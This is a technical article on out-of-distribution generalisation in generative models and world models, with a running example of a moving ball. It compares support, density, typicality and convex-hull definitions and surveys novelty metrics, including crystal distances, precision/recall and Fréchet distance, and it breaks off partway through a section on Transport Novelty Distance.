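# How far generated worlds depart from their training data: out-of-distribution generalisation as a matter of degree

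## Generated worlds and the data they are learned from

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct results in cases unlike those it learned from. Machine learning researchers have long studied it in programs that classify or predict, such as those that label photographs. They now also study it in generative models, which learn from many examples and then produce new ones. Their output includes pictures, film clips, weather forecasts and scenes that a person can walk around in, and most of it matches nothing in the training data exactly. It is harder to say how far the output departs from that data, and whether it stays correct as it does.

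People often want these models for situations where data are scarce. Waymo, the driverless-car company, uses the model behind Google's Genie worlds to simulate rare traffic scenes, such as an elephant on the road or a tornado, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, an interview with two members of the Genie team. Such a simulation is very useful if the traffic reacts to the elephant as real traffic would, but a driving system could learn the wrong thing from it if the traffic behaves as though the elephant weren't there.

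### Distributions and samples

In a million photographs of dogs, Labradors on grass are common, dogs on surfboards appear occasionally, and six-legged dogs hardly ever do. A probability distribution describes this pattern by giving high probability to common kinds of picture and low probability to rare ones. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution that researchers assume a model's training examples come from. Nobody observes the distribution itself. Researchers have only a finite set of examples, and outsiders who study a commercial model usually don't have access to those examples.

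A *sample* is a single draw from a distribution, like one roll of a die. A generative model uses its training examples to approximate the training distribution, then draws new samples from the approximation. Although the aim is to match the training distribution, the model's output can depart from it for two reasons. First, the approximation is imperfect, so some samples land where no real photograph would. Second, most models generate under a condition, such as a caption, an opening image or a button press, and a user can supply a condition that no training example contained.

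### Diffusion and step-by-step prediction

Most image and video generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove the noise step by step. In training, a program takes a real picture and adds random noise of a known strength σ. The network receives only the noisy result, x, and has to estimate the clean original. Many originals could lie behind a badly corrupted picture, and the estimate with the smallest average squared error is the average of them all, weighted by how probable each one is given x. Call that estimate D(x). Then

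score(x) = (D(x) − x) / σ²

gives the direction in which the noisy example becomes more probable, which is the quantity researchers call the *score*. To generate a picture, the program begins with pure noise and takes many small steps guided by the score, lowering σ as it goes, until a clean picture remains. At no point does it look up a training picture. The training data act only through the network's estimates.

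The other main method builds an example piece by piece. The network predicts the next piece from the pieces so far, the program appends the prediction, and the longer sequence becomes the next input. Chatbots write text this way. When the pieces are moments in time, a long prediction of this kind is called a *rollout*. A small error in one frame of a rollout becomes part of the input for the next. That input then differs slightly from anything in training, so the next prediction is a little less reliable and the errors grow. In *Genie 3*, Google DeepMind's announcement of an earlier Genie model, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) gave this accumulation of inaccuracies as the reason generating an environment step by step is generally harder than generating an entire video. A rollout can therefore leave the training distribution even when the user asked for something ordinary.

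The two methods also mix. A system can predict one frame at a time and use diffusion to draw each frame.

### Neural simulators

A *neural simulator*, or world model, is a neural network that predicts how a world's state or appearance will change, often in response to actions. The sequence of states or frames that it produces is a *generated world*. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, put the job in one line:

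s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the present state, a is an action and s′ is the next state. The line means that the next state is drawn from a distribution that depends on the present state and the action. Using a distribution allows for chance, since a dropped glass may or may not break. The physics engine in a video game also produces the next state, using rules that a programmer wrote. A neural simulator has to learn its rules, or whatever it uses in their place, from examples.

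Video models, the most familiar kind, turn a sentence, an image or a few opening frames into a clip. The Genie researchers told heise online that conventional video generators produce the whole clip at once, so a viewer cannot intervene partway through.

Genie 3, released in August 2025, generated interactive worlds at 24 frames per second, basing each frame on the text description, the earlier frames and the user's actions. Its successor, Genie 4, came out on 27 October 2026. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, described it as a real-time simulator with its own sound and more natural human movement. A user starts with a description or an image, moves through the scene, and can type further instructions while it runs, for instance to change the weather or add a character. Other Google models help to steer it. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and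 move*, described how the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash splits a complicated event into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user interferes.

The product page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, has prompts for a landscape made entirely of stained glass, a river of pink satin winding through a meadow, and a dragon race from the rider's point of view. The limitations it lists are that objects and visual details drift as a simulation runs longer, scenes with several interacting characters remain difficult, and continuous interaction lasts around a minute. Gangwar reported at launch that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes. Trusted testers had the model first. Google opened it to eligible subscribers of its AI Ultra plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*) and to software developers a day later (Google, 2026,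 *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*).

AI weather models represent the state of the world as a long list of numbers rather than as pictures. The numbers give temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at many heights above a grid that covers the globe. A typical model predicts the state six hours ahead, and forty such steps make a ten-day forecast. The training data usually come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of several decades of past weather that meteorologists make by combining observations with a physics-based model. To see how far a weather model reaches beyond its data, researchers can easily check whether a forecast wind speed exceeds the record, and within days they can compare the forecast with what really happened, whereas neither check is possible for a generated stained-glass landscape.

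### The textbook definition, and a ball

Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution of test cases. By the textbook definition, a test is in distribution if Q equals P and out of distribution otherwise. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used this definition to study video models trained on simulated moving objects, and singled out the case where a physical quantity falls outside the range seen in training. For a single example, people usually ask whether P could have produced it. Both criteria give a yes-or-no answer, and both are awkward to apply to real data because nobody can write P down.

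A simplified version of one of their experiments serves as a running example. A coloured ball crosses an empty screen at constant speed, as the law of inertia requires. In every training clip, its speed is between 1 and 4 units. The model receives the first three frames, which are enough to determine the speed, and generates the rest. Here researchers do know P, because they wrote the program that samples from it, so they can tell that a ball moving at 2 units is in distribution and one moving at 5 units is out of distribution.

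Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) concluded in *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 works, that current world models have learned which visual patterns tend to follow which in their training data, but not the physical laws behind those patterns. This verdict is common in the field, but it is very hard to check inside the training range. In the ball example, one network might have learned that speed stays constant, and another that clips which begin a certain way continue a certain way, yet both would generate the same clip at 2 units. Researchers can tell the networks apart only where their outputs differ, which is why Kang and colleagues judged what a model had learned by its predictions in unseen cases.

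### Unfamiliar inputs, novel outputs and changed laws

People use "out of distribution" for at least three situations, and arguments about generative models go wrong when the two sides mean different ones.

Sometimes the input is unfamiliar. The opening frames show a ball at 5 units, the law of inertia still holds, and a correct continuation exists, but the model has no close precedent for it. Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) used "out of distribution" in roughly this sense in *Dreaming in Distribution*. They collected 1,487 videos of real mishaps, cut each one at the moment the mishap becomes unavoidable, such as when a running child begins to stumble, and had video models continue from there. The makers of such models do not disclose their training data, so Peddi and colleagues counted a clip as out of distribution if it departed from everyday routine. They did not claim that the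 training data held nothing like it, which seems wise because the internet contains many videos of people falling over.

At other times people mean that the output is novel, whatever the input was. "A landscape of stained glass" consists of common words, yet the explorable scene generated from it may not resemble any recorded video. An ordinary input can also lead to a novel output, as when a ball enters at a speed of 2 units and the generated ball moves off at 9.

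The law governing the world can also change. Suppose the ball now rolls through syrup and loses half its speed every second. In the notation of Xing and colleagues, p(s′ | s, a) is now a different distribution, whereas an unfamiliar input changes only which states s turn up. A ball that enters the syrup at 2 units may look familiar, but the continuation that was right throughout training is now wrong. It would be odd to blame the model for this unless the opening frames showed the ball already slowing or a prompt mentioned the syrup. Weather in a warming climate is mainly a case of unfamiliar inputs, though it is easily mistaken for a change of law. Unprecedented temperatures appear, but the equations of air flow stay the same.

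### Novelty and correctness

Novelty and correctness are separate. Suppose the ball again starts at a speed of 5 units. If the generated ball continues at 5, the clip is novel and right. If it slows to 4, the clip has moved back towards the training data and is wrong. This is *reversion*, a drift towards values or events that are common in the training data when the input is unfamiliar. If the ball speeds up to 7, the clip is also wrong, but it is further from the training data than the correct clip. A ball that starts at 2 and stays at 2 is familiar and right, like a great deal of useful output. A measure of novelty alone would rank the clip at 7 units first, and a measure of visual quality might pass all four.

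Measuring novelty requires *reference data*, the particular dataset with which the output is compared, and a way to compute the output's distance from it. Measuring correctness requires a right answer instead. Kang and colleagues located the ball in each generated frame, calculated its speed from the change in position, and averaged the difference from the speed in the simulator, which served as the right answer. The resulting error can be large or small at any distance from the training data.

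Everyday scenes have no simulator to supply the correct outcome, so researchers get it from other sources. *PhyGround* (2026), a standard test for video models, pairs each of 250 prompts with an expected physical outcome and covers 13 physical laws, from solid-body mechanics to optics. It breaks each law down into questions about things a viewer can see, and 459 people answered them for videos from eight models. Peddi and colleagues could compare generated clips with the rest of each real recording. They scored whether the right event happened separately from whether the motion was physically plausible, because a clip can look realistic and show the wrong outcome. A clip can also show the right outcome at a different speed from the recording, which a simple frame-by-frame comparison would penalise.

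There is no real recording to compare with Genie 4's dragon race, so the race can be correct only in a weaker sense, such as following the prompt or keeping the castle where it was when the rider looks back.

### Interpolation, recombination and extrapolation

Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how they relate to the training data. Suppose researchers train a model on clips of a ball moving at various speeds, leaving out every speed between 2 and 3 units, and then test it at 2.5. This is *interpolation*, prediction for values between those seen in training. Models interpolate in a weak sense all the time, because a finite set of clips is unlikely to include a ball moving at exactly 2.3718 units, but leaving out a band of speeds makes the gap wide enough to study.

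If the ball also varies in size, and every small ball in training is slow and every large ball fast, then a small, fast ball requires *recombination*, which is prediction for an unseen combination of parts that were each seen in training. The technical literature often calls this combinatorial generalisation. Kang and colleagues placed it between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution cases, since the size and the speed are each familiar and only the pairing is new. Under the textbook definition, small, fast balls are out-of-distribution because P gives them a probability of zero. The stained-glass landscape is presumably recombination on a huge scale, with glass from some examples and hills from others, though checking that would require access to the training data.

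*Extrapolation* is prediction for values outside the range seen in training, such as a ball at 5 units or half a unit. A ball at 4.1 units and a ball at 40 are equally out of distribution by the yes-or-no test, but hardly anyone would expect a model to predict both equally well.

Even for the ball, the label depends on whether one compares single frames or successive ones. Each frame of the clip at 5 units shows a ball on an empty screen, just like the frames in the training set. Only the distance the ball moves from one frame to the next is new.

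## Four ways to define "outside the training distribution"

Researchers have at least four exact definitions of when a single example, such as one clip or one storm, is outside the training distribution P: when P gives it zero probability, when its density under P is low, when it is untypical of samples from P, or when it lies beyond the convex hull of the training data. These definitions give different answers even for a clip of a ball crossing an empty screen.

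### Support

The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes it can produce. More exactly, a point belongs to the support if every region around it, however small, has a probability above zero. If a program picks the ball's speed evenly from the range 1 to 4, the support is that range, and a speed of 5 is outside it.

Now suppose the program picks speeds from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Almost all the training speeds still fall between 1 and 4. But the curve's height never reaches zero, so the support now includes every speed, even negative ones, at which the ball goes backwards. A speed above 5 would turn up about three times in ten million clips, and a speed of 40 would never turn up in practice, yet both are inside the distribution by this test.

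Another problem with real data is that a finite dataset does not reveal the support of the distribution it came from. Suppose speeds above 4 have a probability of one in a million. A training set of 100,000 clips then has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, and nobody could tell from the clips whether such speeds have zero probability under P or are merely rare. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) gave an example with pictures in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Photographs of animals and photographs of house numbers have the same support if both contain even slight Gaussian noise, because the noise makes the density of each set non-zero for every possible picture.

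The test works well when researchers write the program that makes the data. *Positional Attention* (2024), which studies networks that learn to carry out algorithms on lists of numbers, calculates how often a test list falls inside the training support. The chance is at most 44% for lists of two numbers at twice the training scale, and at most 0.34% for lists of eight numbers at ten times the training scale.

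Theorists care about support because more data from P cannot settle the cases outside it. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) considers a learner choosing among a finite set of yes-or-no rules. If every possible input has some probability in training, a large enough sample will very probably expose every disagreement between the rules. If some inputs have none, learning can fail however much data the learner gets. For the ball, a million more clips from the range 1 to 4 would not distinguish a network that has learned inertia from one that only continues familiar clips.

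### Low density

The second test uses density, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. It sets a threshold, for instance the density that 95% of samples from P exceed, and counts anything below it as outside. For the Gaussian speeds, balls moving at between about 1.5 and 3.5 units count as inside. Density also shows how far outside a speed is. The density at 5 units is roughly 270,000 times lower than at the peak, and at 40 units it is lower by a factor with more than 1,200 digits.

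Researchers can control the density of the pictures a model generates. *Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative* (2026) describes an experiment in which a diffusion model for small photographs produced pictures at a chosen degree of improbability. Each step up in the target, from 50 to 250, lowered the pictures' densities.

Nobody knows the true density of real pictures, so researchers train a generative model and use the density it assigns, usually called the *likelihood*. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) did this with Glow, a model that turns a picture into random noise by reversible steps, so the picture's density can be calculated exactly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs of things like frogs, horses and trucks. It gave higher densities to SVHN, a set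 of house numbers from Google Street View, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. People still argue about this result. In bits per dimension, the usual unit, a lower figure means a higher density, and the new photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits. The model therefore gave a typical house number about 2^3300 times the density of a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph.

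The same thing happened when they trained Glow on celebrity faces or replaced it with two other kinds of model. Averaging five Glow models made no difference. But a model trained on house numbers did not favour the photographs. Pictures of a single flat colour received the highest likelihoods of all, at 0.589 bits. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that the pixel values have about the same average in both sets but vary less in the house numbers. As a check, they pulled the pixels of both sets towards middle grey, and the likelihoods rose.

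Diffusion models have the same problem, as Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) found in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models towards the highest-likelihood pictures they could find. The results looked like cartoons or were blurred, although the training data contained no cartoons and ordinary sampling never produces such pictures. On a set of face photographs, likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the picture. Likelihood in these models seems largely to measure how simple a picture is, which has little to do with whether it resembles the training data.

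Oddly, a model can give house numbers a very high density and still never generate one. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explained that this is possible because probability is density multiplied by volume. Their example, with numbers added here, is a three-dimensional distribution made of two distant clouds. One is a disc, 1 unit wide in two directions and 0.0001 thick, that holds 99.9% of the probability. The other is a needle, 1 unit long and 0.0001 thick in both other directions, that holds the remaining 0.1%. The centre of the needle has ten times the density of the centre of the disc, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle. A thinner needle could have an even higher density and produce even fewer samples.

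Simple pictures are like the needle because they can vary in fewer ways. Kamkari and colleagues estimated the number of directions in which pictures can vary around a given point, and counted a picture as inside the training distribution only if both this number and its density were high. They scored detectors on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. For a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, density alone scored 0.064, which means it almost always ranked house numbers as more likely to be inside than CIFAR-10 pictures. Using both measures scored 0.944. With celebrity faces in place of house numbers, using both scored only 0.648, so the number of directions probably doesn't fully explain why density fails.

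### Densities change when the data are re-encoded

Le Lan and Dinh made a more basic objection, which would apply even to a model that had learned P perfectly. The same thing can have many descriptions, and its density depends on which one the researcher picks. If z is a new description of x, obtained by a smooth and reversible rule, then

p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|

so density falls where the new description spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. (In many dimensions, a determinant takes the place of the slope.)

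When the ball's speeds are spread evenly from 1 to 4, every speed has the same density, 1/3. If we instead describe each clip by the ball's energy, which grows with the square of the speed, a ball at speed 1 has four times the density of a ball at speed 4. If we describe each clip by how long the ball takes to cross the screen, a ball at speed 4 has sixteen times the density of a ball at speed 1. Speed, energy and crossing time contain the same information here, but which ball counts as more unusual depends on which of the three we use.

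Le Lan and Dinh proved that if a distribution's density is positive everywhere, some re-encoding gives every point the same density, and others can produce any ranking of the points by density. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

Le Lan and Dinh largely accept that nobody encodes pictures to mislead a detector, but they point out that the usual encoding already results from choices about cameras, film and resizing that had nothing to do with finding outliers. An ordinary choice can also have a large effect. Dauncey and colleagues converted twenty CIFAR-10 photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, which changed each photograph's likelihood by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. Two photographs can therefore move relative to each other by more than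 the 1.07 bits that separated the photographs from the house numbers.

A stronger reply relies on support, because re-encoding can change a positive density but cannot make a zero density positive. Kamkari and colleagues find it extremely plausible that no picture belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If the supports are separate, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give SVHN's house numbers zero density in every encoding, and the paradox must come from errors in the trained models. Le Lan and Dinh instead assume that the density is positive everywhere, which the argument about noise backs up. The dispute is hard to settle because it depends on the support of a distribution that nobody can observe.

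Dividing the density under P by the density under a second, background distribution avoids the problem. Re-encoding changes both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed. But choosing the background requires guessing in advance what out-of-distribution data looks like.

### The typical set

The needle and the disc showed that dense places can be places where samples hardly ever fall. This is normal in high dimensions, and it needs no odd shapes. Consider a Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, where each of the 1,000 coordinates is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at a point x is

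p(x) = (2π)^(−500) · exp(−‖x‖² / 2)

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, where every coordinate is zero. But the squared distance of a sample is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so it comes to about 1,000, give or take 45. The distance itself is therefore about √1000, or 31.6, and rarely strays from that by more than 1.5. The chance that a sample lands even half as close to the origin is below one in 10^138.

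The density at the origin is e^500 times the density where samples typically land, but the region around the origin has very little volume. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r^999, so samples almost never land near the origin despite its higher density. If the 1,000 numbers were the pixels of a picture and the mean were plain grey, the grey picture would have the highest density, but samples would look like static.

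Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that this is what happens with house numbers. Their test uses the *typical set*, an idea from information theory. Let H be the entropy of P, which is the average of −log p(x) over samples. An example is typical if

| −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε

for some small ε. In words, its density must be close to the density that samples usually have, and an example can fail by being too dense as well as by not being dense enough. For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the left side works out as half the difference between ‖x‖² and 1,000. It is usually about 20 for a sample, and 500 for the origin.

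In practice they averaged −log p over a small batch of pictures and compared the result with the average for the training data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number pictures and every batch of ten, and it wrongly flagged about 1% of batches of new CIFAR-10 photographs. It failed in other cases. A different model, trained on small pictures of clothing, gave pictures of letters the same range of likelihoods as the clothing, and the test flagged about 1% of the letter batches even with 25 pictures in each. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 photographs were closer to the training average than new faces were.

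These failures are unsurprising because the test reduces a whole picture to one number. In the Gaussian example, the point whose 1,000 coordinates all equal 1 lies exactly √1000 from the origin, so it is typical by this measure, even though it looks nothing like 1,000 random draws. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) presents a test that would catch this point. The test runs a reversible model backwards to turn a picture into noise, then checks whether the values in the noise follow a bell curve and are independent of one another. In the paper's comparisons across datasets, this worked better than either density or typicality.

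The encoding problem also affects typicality. If a re-encoding gives every point the same density, every point is typical. Dauncey and colleagues noted, citing earlier theoretical work, that no test of a single example can work against every possible source of outsiders, so the researcher has to supply some idea of what counts as different.

### The convex hull

The fourth test is whether a point lies outside the *convex hull* of the training set, regardless of its probability. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. For a single variable such as speed, it is the range from the lowest training value to the highest. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The small, fast ball from the recombination example lies outside the hull.

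Many people use the hull to define interpolation and extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, took up this definition and showed that in more than about 100 dimensions almost nothing counts as interpolation. They cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull tends to

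- 1, if N is greater than 2^(d/2) / d
- 0, if N is less than 2^(d/2) / d

For d = 100 the threshold is about 11 trillion points. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, it would be about 10^459.

The 1,000-dimensional Gaussian shows why. A new sample lies about 31.6 units from the origin. The training points were drawn independently of it, so their positions along the line from the origin through the sample follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The furthest of a million training points will be about 5 units along that line. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training points, so the hull also ends at about 5, far short of the sample. It would take about 10^219 training points for even one to reach as far as the sample.

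Balestriero and colleagues found the same with real pictures. The share of test pictures inside the training hull fell exponentially as the number of pixels used increased. The researchers repeated the test with subsets of the 512 internal numbers that a trained image classifier computes from each picture. With 10 numbers, 92% of CIFAR test pictures were inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20, 21% were inside, and with 30, none were.

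The paper's conclusion is more modest than its title, which sounds like a claim that networks are very good at extrapolating. Image classifiers do well on test pictures that nearly all lie outside the hull, so being inside or outside it is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise, and the field needs a better geometric definition. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already reached part of this conclusion, that when data vary in enough ways, even a new example from the training distribution requires extrapolation.

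Balestriero and colleagues point out that the dimension that matters for the hull in pixel space is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, not the number of underlying variables. This dimension can be very large even when the clips vary in only one way. If only the ball's speed varies, one number determines all the pixel values in a clip, perhaps a million of them, but the clips can lie along a curve that spans many dimensions. The average of a clip at 2 units and a clip at 3 units shows two faint balls drifting apart. No weighted average of other clips gives one sharp ball at 2.5, so that clip is outside the hull of the pixels even though its speed is well inside the range of speeds.

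The more sensible conclusion seems to be that pixel space is the wrong place to draw the hull, as Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) argued in reply in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He took small image classifiers whose last hidden layer represents each picture with 128 numbers, and trained a second network to compress and restore those numbers. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and better classifiers needed fewer. In that compressed space, most test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures.

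Balestriero and colleagues had warned against this kind of compression. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of all the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. In the results, many corners appeared to lie between others, so compression can create interpolation that was not there before. Bonnasse-Gahot's version is harder to dismiss because the compressed numbers kept the information the classifier needed. But his evidence comes from small networks that label pictures, and a generator has to keep far more detail. Researchers who wrote the simulation themselves already know its variables and don't need to compress anything. In one experiment on simulated collisions, the hull of those variables predicted a video model's errors.

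Bonnasse-Gahot also found that a test picture's distance to the nearest training picture predicted mistakes much better than whether it lay inside the hull. He could compare pictures inside and outside the hull because, with each picture compressed to 16 numbers, about half the test pictures lay outside. The model was usually right about pictures just outside the hull if they were close to a training example, but it was less reliable on pictures inside the hull that were far from any example.

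### Which tests give a degree

Suppose the training speeds are spread evenly over the ranges 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, and the test speeds are 2.5, 4.1 and 40. The support test correctly puts all three outside the training distribution, because P could not have produced them, and re-encoding the speeds doesn't change that. But like any yes-or-no test, it doesn't distinguish 4.1, which is just above the training range, from 40, which is far above it.

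Density is no better here, because the true density is zero at all three speeds. It gives a graded answer only if P has tails, as the Gaussian does, or if a trained model smooths the edges of P, and in the second case the grading partly reflects the model. Density does distinguish rare examples from common ones, even within the support. The typical set keeps this distinction without the mistake of treating the densest point as the most normal.

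Only the hull distinguishes a value between the training examples from one beyond them. It puts 2.5 inside and both 4.1 and 40 outside. A value is either inside the hull or outside it, but the distance to the hull is a matter of degree, with 4.1 lying 0.1 units beyond it and 40 lying 36 units beyond. *Over-parameterization* (2022) applies this distance to pictures. All the test pictures it considers fall outside the training hull, but the extent of the extrapolation is "significant yet limited".

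| Test | Does it give a degree? | Does re-encoding change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Support | No | No |
| Density | Yes, but in high dimensions the densest points can be the least like samples | Yes |
| Typical set | Yes, by how far −log p(x) is from its average | Yes |
| Convex hull | Not by membership, but distance to the hull does | Yes, apart from stretching, shifting or rotating the data, which can change the distances but not who is inside |

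Every test that yields a degree therefore depends on how the researcher describes the data. For the ball, speed is an obvious choice. For a generated landscape, the researcher has to decide which differences matter before measuring how far it lies from the training data. Bonnasse-Gahot's results suggest that the researcher may then not need a boundary, and could instead measure the distance to the nearest training examples.

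## Measuring how far a generated sample lies from the training data

### The nearest training example

The simplest *novelty score* for a generated example is its distance from the most similar training example. Let F be a function that turns an example into a list of numbers, and let y₁, …, yₘ be the reference data. The score of a generated example x is

n(x) = minⱼ ‖F(x) − F(yⱼ)‖

The lists of numbers that F produces make up the *feature space*. For clips of a moving ball, F could return the speed. For pictures, researchers usually use the internal numbers of a trained image classifier, which tend to be similar for pictures of similar things. An exact copy of a training example scores zero.

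*Beyond Statistical Similarity* (Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), a review of measures for engineering design, lists the distance between a generated sample and the training data twice: once as a measure of similarity, where designers should minimise the distance, and once as a measure of novelty, where they should maximise it.

A generated sample's distance from the training data means little without a comparison. Suppose a generated picture lies 0.8 from the nearest training picture. Researchers can compute the same distance for real pictures that they held out of training. If the held-out pictures average 0.75 and one in twenty exceeds 1.1, the generated picture is about as far from the training set as a typical new picture of the same kind. If they average 0.2 and hardly any exceed 0.4, a distance of 0.8 is unusual. In either case, a generated picture at 0.01 is probably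 a near copy.

The comparison also corrects for the size of the dataset. Suppose there are 300 training clips, with speeds drawn uniformly at random between 1 and 4. A new clip from the same program will lie about 0.005 units, on average, from the nearest training speed. With only 30 training clips, the average is about 0.05. A ball at speed 4.1 will typically lie about 0.11 units from the nearest of the 300 speeds and 0.2 from the nearest of the 30. That is about 22 times the average distance for a new clip with the larger dataset, but only 4 times with the smaller one.

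### A continuous score for crystals

Materials scientists use generative models to propose new crystals and want to know whether the proposals are in fact new. They usually test this with a program that compares two crystals. The program first checks whether they have the same chemical composition. If they do, it aligns the two structures as closely as it can and reports a match if every atom is within a set distance of its counterpart. A generated crystal counts as novel if it matches nothing in the training set.

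In *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling*, Negishi, Park and colleagues (2025) replaced this yes-or-no test with the distance to the nearest training crystal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance combines differences in composition and structure. The composition part is the least total change needed to turn one mix of elements into the other, where exchanging chemically similar elements counts as a small change. The structure part compares the average distance from an atom to its nearest neighbour, its second nearest, and so on up to the hundredth. They weight composition 0.78 and structure 0.22, because the structural distances vary more and would otherwise dominate.

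By this measure, the common form of zinc oxide lies 0.114 from another form of zinc oxide, 0.699 from gallium nitride, which has the same structure, and 0.881 from bismuth telluride, which differs in both composition and structure. The matching program labels all three pairs "different".

Negishi and colleagues had other reasons for rejecting the yes-or-no test. Someone has to pick the threshold, and a tiny shift in the atoms can flip the result. The matches can also be inconsistent, since crystal A may match B and B may match C while A doesn't match C. As a result, the share of a model's crystals that don't repeat an earlier one, a related measure, can depend on the order of the crystals. When they shuffled the same 10,000 crystals, though, the share only varied between 0.9940 and 0.9947. A more serious problem is that most generated crystals have compositions that the training set lacks,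 so the program usually stops before it compares any structures.

### Noise scores as highly novel

Negishi and colleagues scored the novelty of 10,000 crystals from each of seven models against a training set of 27,136 crystals. Most of the models had a higher average novelty than real crystals from the held-out test set. CDVAE, an early model, had the highest average, but 96.5% of its crystals fail the usual threshold for stability. Of its five most novel crystals, one broke basic rules of chemistry and three were probably unstable.

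Almost all possible arrangements of atoms are bad, and a bad arrangement is usually far from every real crystal, just as a picture of pure static is far from every photograph. Quality therefore has to be measured separately. Negishi and colleagues multiply the novelty score by scores for uniqueness and stability. The stability score falls from 1 to 0 as the crystal's estimated energy rises, so an implausible crystal scores zero however novel it is. The estimate is imperfect, since about 4.9% of the crystals in their database that chemists have made would also score zero.

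*Death of the Novel(ty)* compares a common measure of novelty in text, which rewards sequences of words that are absent from a reference collection, with 8,618 annotations by expert writers. Of the expressions that scored in the top quarter on this measure, the writers judged only about 9% to be creative.

A short distance from the training data doesn't guarantee quality. Regenwetter and colleagues show two bicycle frames that most distance measures would rank as the most similar pair among thousands. One has a break in its geometry, and under the same load one frame bends more than a hundred times as much as the other.

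### Precision, recall and the Fréchet distance

To check whether a model keeps producing the same few things, researchers compare the whole set of generated samples with a set of real ones. Scoring samples one at a time doesn't show this repetition.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, start by estimating the region of feature space that real pictures occupy. They draw a sphere around each real picture, just large enough to reach its third-nearest real neighbour. They then do the same for the generated pictures, normally with 50,000 of each, and compute

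- precision, the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one sphere around a real picture
- recall, the share of real pictures that fall inside at least one sphere around a generated picture.

A model that makes excellent pictures of only one face would have high precision and low recall. The spheres are larger where real pictures are sparse, so the method partly adjusts for local spacing. It is still in use; *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, applies it to generated gene activity data.

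A sample outside the spheres lowers precision whatever the reason, which is awkward for anyone interested in novelty. A correct clip of a ball at 5 units would reduce precision just as a clip of static would. Yet a generator that only copies can get a perfect score. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes a generator that outputs only the two training examples that are furthest apart. If each sphere reaches the nearest neighbour instead of the third-nearest, the sphere around each output extends to the other and contains the whole training set. Precision is then 1, and recall is very probably 1 too.

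The Fréchet distance, the standard measure for image generators, has a related weakness. It summarises each set of pictures by the average μ of its features and their covariance Σ, which records how the features vary together. With r for real and g for generated, the squared distance is

‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. One number can't separate quality from variety, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found a striking example among four versions of a face generator. One version made good faces with limited variety, and another made varied faces that were nearly all broken, yet the two had almost the same Fréchet distance. Precision told them apart.

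A generator that reproduces the entire training set has μ_g = μ_r and Σ_g = Σ_r, so its Fréchet distance from the training set is zero, the best possible score. New real photographs would score slightly worse. A low Fréchet distance is therefore not evidence that a model produces anything new.

### Transport Novelty Distance

Hagemann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Transport Novelty Distance*, designed a measure for crystals that gets worse when a model copies. It works in three steps:

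1. A neural network turns each crystal into 32 numbers. Its training pushes it to give a crystal the same numbers after a rotation, a shift or a repetition of the basic cell, and to give different crystals different numbers.
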